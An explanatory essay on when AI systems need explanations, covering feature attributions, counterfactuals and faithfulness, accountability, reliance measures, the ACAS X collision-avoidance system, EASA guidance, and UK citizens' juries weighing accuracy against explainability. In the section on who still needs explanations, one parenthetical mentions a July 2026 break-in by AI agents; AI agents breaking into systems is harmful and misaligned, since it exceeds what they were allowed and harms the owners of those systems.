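# When and why AI systems need explanations

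## What explanations are for and how their effect is measured

An explanation of an AI system's output is information about why the system produced it, given to a particular person for a particular purpose. Computer scientists have tried to provide explanations since the 1970s, when AI mostly meant "expert systems", collections of hand-written rules that had grown too complex for their users to follow. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) dates the present wave of research to 2016 and attributes it to neural networks, which learn from data and form internal rules that people cannot read, to the European Union's data protection regulation of that year, and to industrial firms that wanted to use AI in safety-critical products.

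Researchers and legislators still do not agree on what an explanation should contain. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, which describes an IBM software toolkit, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) say this is because the people who ask for explanations want different things.

### One loan refusal and four people

Suppose Bob applies for a loan. The bank's model, trained on the bank's past lending, rates him as unlikely to repay, so the bank refuses him. Bob wants to know the main reasons and what he could change to get a loan next time, and a description of the model wouldn't help him much.

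The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the model's recommendation before the bank acts on it, so she needs help judging whether that particular recommendation is sound. For an approval, Arya and colleagues suggest showing her similar applicants whom the bank also approved. For Bob, the equivalent would be similar applicants whom the bank turned down.

Bob is one of many thousands of cases for the model's developer, who wants to know for which kinds of applicant the model is more or less confident, in order to improve it. The regulator also looks beyond Bob's case, to check whether the model as a whole complies with the law. Financial supervisors also worry that if nobody understands a model, nobody may notice that it underprices risk, which leads to losses for the firm itself. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International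 Settlements, discusses this concern alongside discrimination.

Bob and the loan officer both need a local explanation, which concerns a single output. The regulator needs a global one, which concerns the whole model's behavior, and the developer will probably want both. The fullest explanation would not suit everyone. In an example from Beaudouin and colleagues, a partly self-driving car does not slow for a cyclist. An investigator needs a detailed record of everything the software computed, while the driver needs to know in time to brake that the car has not recognized the cyclist.

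### Kinds of explanation

A model is interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to follow how its inputs produce its output. For example, a lender might give applicants 2 points for a steady job and 1 point for three years at the same address, subtract 3 points for each missed payment, and lend to anyone with at least 2 points. Bob has a steady job, three years at the same address and one missed payment, so he scores 0 and is refused. Anyone can redo the sum and see that without the missed payment he would have scored 3 and got the loan.

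Many models have too many parts for a person to follow how they produce an output. Their users rely on post-hoc explanations, which are generated in a separate step after the output and may not match how the model produced it.

One common form of explanation is the feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs. Suppose a more complex model gives an average applicant a 60 percent chance of repaying and Bob a 20 percent chance, and the only unusual facts about Bob are a missed payment and a low income. The model would estimate 40 percent with the missed payment alone and 50 percent with the low income alone. The missed payment's share of the 40-point drop depends on the order in which the two facts are added. It accounts for 20 points if added first (from 60 to 40) and 30 points if added after the low income (from 50 to 20). The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory,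 averages each fact's contribution over the possible orders. It assigns 25 points to the missed payment and 15 to the low income, which add up to the full drop.

With two inputs this is easy arithmetic, but the work grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) points out. The widely used tool SHAP therefore only approximates the values. LIME, another popular tool, makes many altered copies of Bob's file, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model is meant to match the original only for files close to Bob's.

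A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to change, for example, "With an income $500 a month higher, you would have got the loan." Its usefulness depends heavily on which input it names. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) contains sample texts for a borrower called Ashley, whom the lender approved with a credit rating of C and would have refused with a rating between D and F. A borrower cannot change a rating directly. A longer version of the text adds conduct that would lead to the worse rating, six months of missed card payments, which she can at least partly control.

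A written rationale gives reasons in ordinary sentences, such as "We refused this loan because the applicant has changed jobs three times in two years." One method in the IBM toolkit learns to supply reasons from the explanations that loan officers attached to earlier decisions, and a language model can write a rationale on request. These rationales are easy to read, but nothing guarantees that they match the calculation behind the decision. Unlike a post-hoc rationale, a reasoning trace is intermediate text that a language model writes before its final answer, but it too may not match the calculation behind that answer.

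The doubt concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez and Kortz, 2017) makes part of this measurable by treating the explanation as a rule that, like the model, takes Bob's file and yields a prediction. The explanation is locally faithful if its prediction matches the model's output for Bob's file and still matches when the file changes slightly. If the bank tells Bob that his income decided the matter, but rejects him again when he reapplies with a higher income and an otherwise identical file, the explanation was unfaithful. A tester can run this check on thousands of files and report how often the explanations pass, without seeing the inside of the model.

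An explanation can pass this test and still be wrong. If income and postcode vary together across all the files the tester tries, an explanation that names income will pass even when the model relies on postcode. To tell which one the model uses, the tester has to vary one and hold the other fixed. People are not a reliable standard of comparison either. Doshi-Velez and Kortz note from the psychological literature that the reasons people give afterwards for their own decisions are notoriously inaccurate.

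### Explanation as one tool of accountability

Bob could have a perfectly faithful explanation and still be unable to act on it. Whether he can depends on who has to answer to whom. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article on European government that applies well beyond it, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a "forum", the person or body to which the actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, but the forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman often has no power to punish anyone but can expose a failing on which a parliament then acts.

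By this definition, transparency is not enough for accountability. A bank could publish a full technical description of its model, and no one in particular would be obliged to read it or entitled to an answer about it. In the loan case, the actor is the bank, because software can't face consequences, and the regulator or a court is a forum in the full sense. Even if the law obliges the bank to give Bob reasons, he becomes part of such a relation only if he has somewhere to take a challenge. Contestation means challenging a decision before someone with the power to change it, so it requires a forum.

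The definition also includes the word "justify", and no explanation method supplies a justification. An attribution might show that Bob lost 12 points because of his postcode, but that describes the model and doesn't settle whether the bank ought to count postcodes against people. The bank's staff made that choice, perhaps without noticing, when they selected the data and trained the model. McDermid and colleagues insist on this distinction and conclude that people must give the reasons for such choices, using the output of the methods as evidence.

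Doshi-Velez and Kortz compare explanation with two alternatives, statistical evidence and theoretical guarantees. Each of the three can establish something the others cannot.

Statistical evidence describes how a system performs over many cases. If the bank lends to more men than women with comparable finances, the figures will show it. Some discrimination can be detected only this way, because each refusal looks reasonable on its own. But the figures are not enough to determine whether the bank treated Bob wrongly. For some systems, though, a good enough record makes it unnecessary to explain each output.

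A theoretical guarantee is a proof that a property holds for every input in its scope. People trust encryption on this basis, without asking for an explanation of each message. A bank could in principle prove that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score in its model. Before it could prove that the model lends fairly, someone would have to define fair lending completely in mathematical terms. Doshi-Velez and Kortz consider such proofs the best tool in the few cases where they are available.

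Explanations are still needed when nobody can state the goal in full, or when the inputs may be wrong. If the missed payment in Bob's file belongs to another man with the same name, the approval statistics will not show the error, and the proof about income will still hold. But Bob knows he has never missed a payment, so he will spot the error at once if he is given a list of the main reasons for the decision.

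A global explanation can also reveal differences between models that performance figures don't show. McDermid and colleagues describe two neural networks for predicting when an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. Their accuracy on 231 test admissions was almost the same, at 86.5 and 87.1 percent. Feature attributions showed that age and gender carried almost no weight in the less accurate network and noticeably more in the other. A regulator who saw only the accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either. The attributions do not prove that the less accurate network is unbiased, since other measurements can stand in for age or gender, but a regulator can use them to decide what to investigate first.

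Requiring AI systems to explain their decisions can mean extra work for designers, who may have to make the system record the inputs and steps behind each decision. Without that record, there is nothing to base a later explanation on. The requirement may also push a firm toward a simpler and less accurate model. Doshi-Velez and Kortz think society might well accept a slightly less accurate lending model in return for being able to check it for discrimination, but they would not apply the same requirement to a toaster.

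### Measuring what an explanation does to its recipient

An explanation helped Bob if he found the error in his file, or if he changed what he could and got the loan. It is harder to measure whether an explanation helped the loan officer, because she has to follow good recommendations and reject bad ones, and an explanation can make her better at one and worse at the other. Most experiments on explanations involve people in her position.

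Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Discernment combines the two by subtracting the share of wrong outputs a person accepts from the share of right outputs they accept. A person who accepts every right output and no wrong ones scores 100 points, while one who accepts both at the same rate scores 0, whatever that rate is.

In a hypothetical example, an AI system gives 100 answers, 80 of which are right. A person judges these answers without explanations, then judges a comparable set with explanations.

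| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 60 (75%) | 72 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 8 (40%) | 14 (70%) |
| Correct judgments, of 100 | 60 + 12 = 72 | 72 + 6 = 78 |
| Discernment | 75 − 40 = 35 points | 90 − 70 = 20 points |

A judgment is correct if the person accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. Correct judgments rose from 72 to 78 with explanations, but the person became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The explanations made the person more likely to accept any answer, especially a wrong one, and the total rose only because most of the answers were right. A researcher who reported only that total would wrongly conclude that the explanations had helped. Accepting all 100 answers without reading them would have scored 80, higher than either column, with a discernment of zero.

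If only half of the answers are right, and the person accepts right and wrong ones at the same rates as before, the correct judgments are 37.5 + 30 = 67.5 in 100 without explanations and 45 + 15 = 60 with them. The apparent benefit has become a loss, although neither the person nor the explanations have changed. If a share *p* of the answers is right, the explanations change the share of correct judgments by 15*p* − 30(1 − *p*) percentage points, so they raise the total only when *p* is above two thirds and lower it when *p* is below that. Discernment stays at 35 points without explanations and 20 with them, whatever the value of *p*. In practice, people may well grow warier once they notice that a system is often wrong, which would change the acceptance rates somewhat, but the total alone cannot separate the person's skill from the system's.

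Not all experimenters report the figures needed for this calculation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, selected because they measured appropriate reliance in some objective way. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 overreliance and only 8 underreliance. Many also asked participants how much they trusted the system, but trust differs from appropriate reliance, since a person can trust a system highly without having examined any of its advice.

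Discernment is also an incomplete measure, because it does not show whether a loan officer who accepts a correct recommendation weighed it or already held the same view. Most of the experiments therefore ask participants for their own answer first, then show them the AI's answer and let them change theirs. Researchers can then count how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started out right kept their answer despite wrong advice. Nearly all of these results call for caution, because the participants in 20 of the 22 studies were novices, mostly lay people or crowd workers, who may behave differently from a loan officer with years of practice. About a third of the studies also used a simulated AI system.

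The officer also has a queue of files to get through. Verification cost is the time and effort a person needs to check whether an output is right. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people weigh this effort against what a correct answer is worth to them. An explanation that points the officer to the one entry in Bob's file that she should look up makes checking easier and could raise her discernment. If the explanation merely reads well, checking is no easier than before, and she has a new reason to skip it.

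## Aircraft collision avoidance, trusted without explaining each alert

An airline pilot has no time to check a collision warning, because the other aircraft may be less than a minute away. Procedures require the pilot to follow the warning even if it conflicts with what a controller has just said. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) lists aircraft collision avoidance among the systems that don't need explanations.

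They argue that people need explanations when a problem is incompletely specified, meaning that nobody has written down everything the system should achieve or avoid. For example, even if a lender rules out certain kinds of discrimination, its model may have learned a bias that nobody thought of. A clinical system might aim to control cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. Tests can miss such gaps because they measure only what somebody thought to specify. A person who sees the reasons for an output may notice what is missing from them.

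Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. If sensors give only a rough position for a missile, engineers can calculate how rough it is and allow for it, but they can't do that for a consideration they left out.

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two cases in which a system does not need to explain its decisions. The first is when errors have no significant consequences, as when a machine misreads a postcode and a letter arrives late. The second is when people have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust its decisions even though it is imperfect. Collision avoidance can qualify only under the second, because an error can kill everyone on board two aircraft.

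Collision avoidance does not obviously qualify. In the same paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim list safety as a typical source of incompleteness because nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and surely nobody can list every way two aircraft can approach each other. They also list competing goals, which collision avoidance has, since a more cautious system also gives more unnecessary warnings. They give the example in a single sentence, so the argument that it qualifies has to come from the engineering.

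### How ACAS X chooses an alert

Collision avoidance is the last layer of protection, after flight planning and air traffic control. Two collisions in the United States, over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986, led to a requirement that large aircraft carry a system that works independently of the controllers. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe TCAS, which airliners have carried since the 1990s, and its successor, ACAS X. Both first issue a traffic alert, which warns the pilots that another aircraft is near. If a collision threatens, they issue a resolution advisory, which tells the pilots what to do, for example to descend at at least 1,500 feet per minute.

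TCAS works by rules. It extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and checks how close they will come. If they will come too close, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent and picks whichever leaves more vertical distance. It then looks for the gentlest maneuver in that direction that leaves enough distance. An engineer can follow each of these steps, but the full system has many more rules, and changing one can alter the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict.

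ACAS X replaces most of this with a large table of numbers that engineers calculate in advance. For each situation, the table gives a penalty for every possible advisory, and for issuing none, and the system picks the option with the lowest penalty. For vertical advisories, five quantities describe a situation: the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, the climb or descent rate of each, the advisory already in force, and the time left until they lose horizontal separation.

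To fill in the table, the engineers first assign a large penalty to a collision and small penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. They also need probabilities for what might happen next, so their model treats the other aircraft's accelerations and the pilot's delay in responding as random.

A method called dynamic programming does the rest. It starts from the moment when the horizontal separation runs out, when the aircraft either collide or don't, and works backwards one time step at a time:

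cost of advisory *a* in situation *s* = immediate cost + Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × lowest cost in *s′*

Here *s′* is each situation that might come next, and P is its probability if the system issues *a* in situation *s*. The calculation runs backwards, so it finds the lowest cost in every *s′* before using it.

In flight, the sensors are imprecise, so the exact situation is uncertain. ACAS X therefore considers a set of possible situations and averages the penalties in the table, weighting each situation by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and an advisory 10. If the other aircraft is slightly higher, descending leaves a 1 percent chance of collision, for a penalty of 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 20. Climbing leaves a 30 percent chance, for a penalty of 310. Waiting leaves a 10 percent chance, for a penalty of 100, ignoring any later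 advisory. If the other aircraft is slightly lower, the penalties for climbing and descending are swapped.

| | Other aircraft higher | Other aircraft lower | 80% higher, 20% lower | 50% higher, 50% lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descend | 20 | 310 | 78 | 165 |
| Climb | 310 | 20 | 252 | 165 |
| No advisory | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If the other aircraft is probably higher, the system advises a descent. If the other aircraft is equally likely to be higher or lower, either a climb or a descent could steer into it, so waiting is the best option.

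Katz and colleagues plot a simplified version of the table that contains a similar region. When both aircraft fly level at nearly the same altitude, the system issues no advisory because it is better to wait until it is clear which of them will end up higher. It also issues no advisory when a collision is so close that neither a climb nor a descent would prevent it. The lack of an advisory might puzzle a pilot in either case, but an engineer can find the reason by plotting the table.

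The system adds some penalties to advisories only during the flight, for example to discourage a descent near the ground. If both aircraft carry a system, one system selects its advisory first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb". The second system then adds a large penalty to every advisory that conflicts with the message.

### How engineers tested it

The calculation finds the best advisory for a given set of penalties, but people had to decide how many needless alerts a gain in safety was worth. The engineers spent 15 months alternately running simulations and adjusting the system. Katz and colleagues also describe methods for finding the balance that regulators, manufacturers and pilot associations want. So the problem was incompletely specified at first, much as Doshi-Velez and Kim would expect, and people filled in a good deal of the specification before the system flew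 with passengers.

For the simulations, researchers fitted a statistical model to nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States, which lets them generate new encounters. Their main measure of failure is the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it, so a ratio of 0.1 means the system prevents nine in ten.

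These events are so rare that random simulation might need billions of encounters to give a reliable estimate. Researchers therefore simulate dangerous encounters more often than they occur in reality and correct the statistics afterwards. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to search for the most likely ways the system could fail.

Simulations can miss cases, so researchers also look for theoretical guarantees through formal verification. When researchers compressed the ACAS X table into a neural network to save memory, they needed to know that the network had not acquired some absurd exception. A verification tool can check that the network always advises an upward maneuver when both aircraft are level and the other aircraft is below. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) applies hybrid games,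 which combine continuous motion with the choices of opposing players, to verifying the tables. Such a proof applies only if aircraft and pilots behave as it assumes.

Engineers therefore tested the airliner version in flight too. They flew 279 scripted encounters during development, followed by nine months of flights across the United States in real operating conditions, which led to further changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking of other aircraft. People outside the design team often evaluate such systems as well, and discuss their results in committees that include regulators, manufacturers, and pilots' and controllers' unions.

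Jet airliners now collide in mid-air about once in 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times less often than in 1970. Better air traffic control and training account for some of the improvement. Most of the in-service record comes from TCAS, so trust in ACAS X has to depend more on the tests. Katz and colleagues are also not neutral, since one of them, Mykel Kochenderfer, helped design the ACAS X tables.

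### Why crews follow an advisory at once

Doshi-Velez and Kim group collision avoidance with systems that compute their output without human intervention. On an airliner, though, a pilot has to carry out the advisory and may be hearing other instructions at the same time. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed air traffic control instructions that conflicted with their TCAS advisory. Katz and colleagues consider the design of TCAS a factor in the accident, because its rules can give poor results when aircraft do not behave as the rules assume.

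Under current procedures, a resolution advisory takes priority over a controller's instruction, so the crew doesn't have to work out which is better. Once controllers learn that an aircraft is responding to an advisory, they must stop giving it guidance on separation.

An explanation might have helped the Überlingen crew if it had told them something decisive about the other aircraft and they had had time to take it in. But TCAS projects each maneuver assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds, so a crew that spends longer reading reasons will fly a different maneuver from the one projected. TCAS also coordinates the advisories so that one aircraft goes up and the other down, and a crew that doesn't follow its advisory can defeat the protection of both. Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have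 it and both crews respond.

Engineers try to remove bad advisories beforehand rather than expect pilots to tell good advice from bad, as a loan officer must. They count needless alerts as failures and closely monitor advisories that reverse direction, because pilots who see too many of either may stop trusting the system. Pilots do get a global explanation on the ground, from guides that regulators publish on how the systems work, how well they perform and what their limits are.

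### Who still needs an explanation

Engineers still need detailed explanations, because they have to know why a system misbehaves before they can correct it. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X issues a resolution advisory, it also broadcasts a record of the advisory, which regulators and researchers collect. They learned from these records that TCAS was issuing many needless alerts because its logic did not suit the way the airspace was organized, and the developers of ACAS X used this finding to greatly reduce such alerts.

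Certifiers and manufacturers can read the logic itself, which the industry standards contain in the form of code. After an accident, an investigator with a record of the sensor data could in principle repeat the table lookup and see what each alternative would have cost. This would be a highly faithful explanation, and quite useless to a pilot with seconds to act. (Investigators of the July 2026 break-in by AI agents faced a similar task of reconstruction, with a far less orderly system.)

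EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, makes the same division in its guidance on machine learning. Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in March 2024, says that any safety-related AI system should be explainable, but it distinguishes two requirements. Operational explainability is for flight crews, air traffic controllers and others who use the system at work and need understandable, timely information. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certification authorities, maintenance staff and accident investigators, who need much more detail about the system's inner workings to find errors and bias or to establish what it did in an accident.

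Issue 02 covers systems that learn from data, so it does not describe what regulators required of ACAS X. EASA's newest version, Proposed Issue 03, came out in June 2026 and extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may supervise from a distance or be absent (EASA, 2026). The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) reports that the draft keeps the distinction between operational and development explainability. If no user is present, there may be nobody to receive an operational explanation, and engineers and investigators will depend more on the explanations meant for them.

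The concept paper isn't binding. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists a separate proposal from November 2025 for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. EASA also says in that paper that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that a second proposal will link the specifications to existing aviation rules.

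### What the exemption depends on

EASA states that the need for explainability depends on the audience. The two exemptions don't account for this, because they apply to a system regardless of who wants the explanation. A pilot can follow an advisory without reasons, but an investigator may spend months studying the same advisory. The exemption for trivial errors has the same weakness. Nobody suffers much from missing one job advertisement, but if an ad server shows the advertisement mostly to men, a regulator has good reason to ask why.

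Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge this later in their paper, where they suggest that people's needs vary with their expertise and the time they have. But the second exemption still has to be read more narrowly because of the objection. A person who acts on a well-validated system's outputs may not need reasons for each one, provided that other people have been able to examine why the system behaves as it does.

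Even in this form, the exemption depends on features that many AI systems lack, such as a stable task. Aircraft keep to known physical limits, so past encounters are a reasonable guide to future ones. But this stability doesn't last forever. TCAS gave many more needless alerts as the skies grew more crowded than its designers had assumed. Its protection is also limited in scope. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington although TCAS performed as intended, and a version of ACAS X for helicopters is meant to extend the protection.

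Trusting a system without explanations also requires that its failures be measurable. Radar can show that two aircraft passed within 100 feet of each other, which is clearly a failure. But a bank that refuses a loan to a reliable borrower may never learn that the borrower would have repaid it. Independent testing also helps reveal failures, because a system's designers are the people most likely to miss in testing what they missed in design.

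Finally, a resolution advisory is not a judgment on anyone. It treats everyone on board alike, and the pilot wants the same outcome as the engineers. The families of accident victims will want an account of what happened, but investigators can provide it. A borrower like Bob who is refused a loan has a claim to the reasons for his own refusal, however good the bank's overall record. People disagree about whether accuracy could ever be enough without an explanation for such decisions, and two citizens' juries have considered the question.

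## Four decisions put to two citizens' juries

In February 2019, a jury of 18 people in Coventry spent five days considering whether AI systems should have to explain their decisions if this makes the systems less accurate. Another 18 people did the same in Manchester the following week. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, and a patient safety research center commissioned the two juries. The ICO was preparing guidance on how organizations should explain AI decisions to the people affected.

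A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who question expert witnesses, discuss a policy problem and then give their view. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) analyzed the jurors' votes and reasons. The organizers picked the 36 jurors from 451 applicants to roughly match the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and also tried to match the public's views on automated decisions.

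According to the Jefferson Center, which helped run the juries, the jurors spent the first two days learning about AI and the law, and heard two experts argue for opposite priorities. They then considered four decisions: diagnosing an acute stroke, matching a donated kidney to a patient, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing whether to charge a person with a minor offense or offer a rehabilitation program instead.

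For each decision, the jurors chose between three automated systems. The expert system was less accurate than a human expert, but a person could trace its reasoning from start to finish. The random forest, which combines many decision trees learned from data, was as accurate as a human expert and gave a partial explanation, which showed which factors were important but not how they affected the result. The deep learning system was more accurate than a human expert but gave no explanation.

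### How the jurors voted, and why

| | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney matching | Job screening | Charge or rehabilitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted for the expert system | 0 | 1 (3%) | 7 (19%) | 15 (42%) |
| Voted for the random forest | 5 (14%) | 2 (6%) | 20 (56%) | 13 (36%) |
| Voted for the deep learning system | 31 (86%) | 33 (92%) | 9 (25%) | 8 (22%) |
| Called an explanation very or fairly important | 10 (28%) | 13 (36%) | 24 (67%) | 26 (72%) |

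Thirteen jurors said an explanation was important for kidney matching, but only three jurors voted for a system that offered any explanation, so at least ten of the 13 must have decided that accuracy mattered more.

In the stroke case, the jurors thought mainly about the lives a better diagnosis would save. Doctors don't normally explain to stroke patients how they made the diagnosis, so the jurors felt patients would lose little without an explanation. In the kidney case, a comment from Coventry compared the patient to a lottery winner, who needs to know that he has won but not the order in which the balls came out. The jurors still expected a doctor to deliver the news and answer questions.

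The lottery comparison works only for the patient who gets the kidney. Someone who has waited for years and been passed over again might well want to know why. The few jurors who voted for the random forest thought a partial explanation could help patients improve their chances. Jurors also worried that the data would favor people who were already fairly well, because hospitals know little about how sicker patients would do with a transplant. They asked, too, who would be responsible if a wrong diagnosis killed somebody.

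The jurors gave accuracy less weight in job screening because they doubted there was one best person for a job. They thought better matches would mainly help the recruitment companies' reputation, while a rejected applicant could use an explanation to do better next time.

The jurors argued most passionately about the criminal justice case. Some doubted that any AI system could judge whether a person would reoffend. They wanted an explanation partly because it would give the officer and the offender something to discuss, and might show the offender what to work on. Other jurors pointed out that the deep learning system would lower the risk to the public and remove the bias of individual officers.

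The seriousness of the decision does not account for this pattern, since the jurors gave up the explanation for strokes, even though a missed stroke can kill and a rejected job applicant can usually apply elsewhere. Their reasons suggest that they cared more about what the affected person could do with an explanation. They also suspected more bias in the data on job applicants and offenders than in the stroke data, so they had more use for an explanation there as a check for bias.

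### How much weight the votes can bear

The organizers made up the accuracy levels to give the jurors a clear choice, and did not claim that real systems perform this way. Van der Veer and colleagues point out that a simple model is sometimes about as accurate as a complex one, in which case nobody has to choose between accuracy and an explanation. The votes therefore show which of the two the jurors would give up if they had to choose.

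The set-up may also have made explanations look less useful than they are. ICO (2019) noted that the emphasis on accuracy may have led jurors to trust the systems and give too little thought to what explanations could add. A juror who accepts that a system beats every human expert has little reason to want an explanation that would help someone catch its mistakes.

The witnesses also differed between cases. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two, they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to them. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the medical and non-medical votes harder to compare.

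All three options were automated, so jurors could not vote for a person to decide, though many probably would have. In a survey of 2,074 adults reported by the RSA, a British charity, 60 percent opposed automated decisions in recruitment and criminal justice. Some jurors may have voted for the expert system because they wanted human involvement. A Manchester group, for instance, praised it for allowing more interaction with police officers.

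The two juries saw the same materials and heard the same witnesses but voted differently on job screening. In Manchester, each system received six votes. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose the random forest, so most of the votes behind its overall majority came from that jury. The votes on the other three decisions were similar in both cities, which makes those results somewhat more trustworthy, but 36 people is still a small sample.

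### What larger surveys found

Surveys can reach more people than juries and change one feature of a decision at a time, but they can't give people five days to think. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies, six in the United States and one in Britain, with 2,475 participants in total.

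In the first three studies, participants rated how important it was that people could understand various AI systems, assuming the systems were accurate. Representative samples in both countries averaged about 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings were about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones. In the first study, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organizing pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI systems that made the decision and those that only advised a person.

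Most uses that allocated something scarce also had high stakes, so the researchers could not separate the effects of scarcity and stakes in these ratings. For the fourth study, they wrote four versions of each of five scenarios. In the vaccine scenario, for example, the stakes and the supply of vaccine could each be high or low. Higher stakes raised the rating by 0.85 points and scarcity raised it by 0.49, and the effect of each did not depend on the other.

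The fifth study described systems that were 60 to 90 percent accurate. Participants cared slightly less about explanations when a system was more accurate, but the average stayed above 3.7 even at 90 percent. None of these five studies asked people to give anything up for an explanation.

The last two did. Participants moved a slider between a completely accurate system that nobody could explain and a completely explainable one that was not at all accurate. On average they leaned toward accuracy, especially when stakes were high or resources scarce. People thus seem most willing to give up an explanation when they most want one. This can happen because high stakes can make both accuracy and explanation more valuable, but increase the value of accuracy more.

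The lean was modest, however: based on the reported statistics, the average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. In the larger of the two studies, with 1,344 people, each participant saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity, and Nussberger and colleagues call the effects of both extremely small. The slider also favored accuracy, because a system that is never right is useless however well people understand it, whereas the juries' least accurate option was only worse than an expert. Nussberger and colleagues add that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive.

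In both the surveys and the juries, many people were willing to give up an explanation for accuracy, at least in medicine. But the slider results are averaged over five scenarios, from vaccines to hiring, so they don't show whether people treat hiring differently, as the jurors did. None of the five scenarios was about criminal justice.

People's answers clearly depend on whether researchers mention that explainable AI may be less accurate. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88 percent preferred explainable AI, but nobody had asked them how much accuracy they would give up for it. Physicians may also want explanations because they, unlike patients, have to answer for the diagnosis.

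### The case for reliability alone

The votes can't show whether the jurors were right to accept an unexplained diagnosis. Several philosophers have argued that they were, and Buijsman discusses each of their arguments in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (2023).

In 2019, Alex John London argued that doctors should choose AI systems as they choose drugs, by testing how well they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still can't say exactly why lithium stabilizes mood. They have sometimes harmed patients by trusting a theory of why a treatment ought to work. If a hospital picks a less accurate system because people can understand it, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have needless tests.

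Buijsman objects that a diagnostic system is more like the doctor than the drug. A doctor who can't explain how aspirin works can still explain why she prescribed it, for example because it helped similar patients in trials, and other doctors can judge that reason. If an opaque system takes over the diagnosis, there may be no such reason for them to judge.

The objection limits London's argument but doesn't defeat it, because a good trial would still justify using the system in general. But his argument depends on outcomes that somebody can check. Doctors can often find out later whether a patient had a stroke, while an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. His argument is therefore much stronger for stroke diagnosis than for job screening.

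Durán and Jongsma (2021) also hold that people may trust a system if it is reliable, but they require both a good test score and experts' judgment that its output is a sound basis for the decision. A system that rated people's criminality from their faces would fail the second requirement even if it did well on test data, because expert knowledge does not support a link between faces and criminality.

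They add an argument against explanation tools. If a tool produces a heat map of the parts of a scan that influenced a diagnosis, the doctor needs a reason to believe the map. A second tool might confirm it, but then she needs a reason to believe that one, and so on without end. Buijsman replies that counterfactual explanations, for one, describe the model's behavior correctly, and a tester can confirm this by changing the input. This stops the regress, although a correct counterfactual describes only a small part of what the model does.

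Krishnan (2020) argues that other methods can serve the purposes people want explanations for. If people want to know whether to believe the system, knowing its reliability is enough. If they worry about discrimination, they can compare its results for different groups and examine its training data. If a doctor and the system disagree, it helps to know which features each relied on, and researchers can test for this without following the whole calculation.

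Her answer on discrimination is persuasive, and Buijsman largely accepts it, though he doubts that such measures will catch every problem. Her answer on disagreement is weaker. Suppose the doctor and the system relied on the same two signs in a brain scan but reached opposite conclusions. A list of features would be the same for both, so it would not show who had weighed the signs correctly. Two doctors who disagreed in this way would ask each other to explain their reasoning.

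In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) points out that all three arguments assume a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough, though none of these philosophers puts it this way. Critics can reject that assumption, or accept it and deny that an accurate system leads to the right outcomes.

### Which decisions need reasons, and who should get them

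Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, thinks the debate wrongly attaches the requirement for an explanation to the decision-maker. He thinks it should apply to any decision that can harm someone, whether a person or a machine makes it. He demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, but doesn't mind if she has none for suddenly starting to dance. It would be odd to conclude from the first case that children must be explainable in general.

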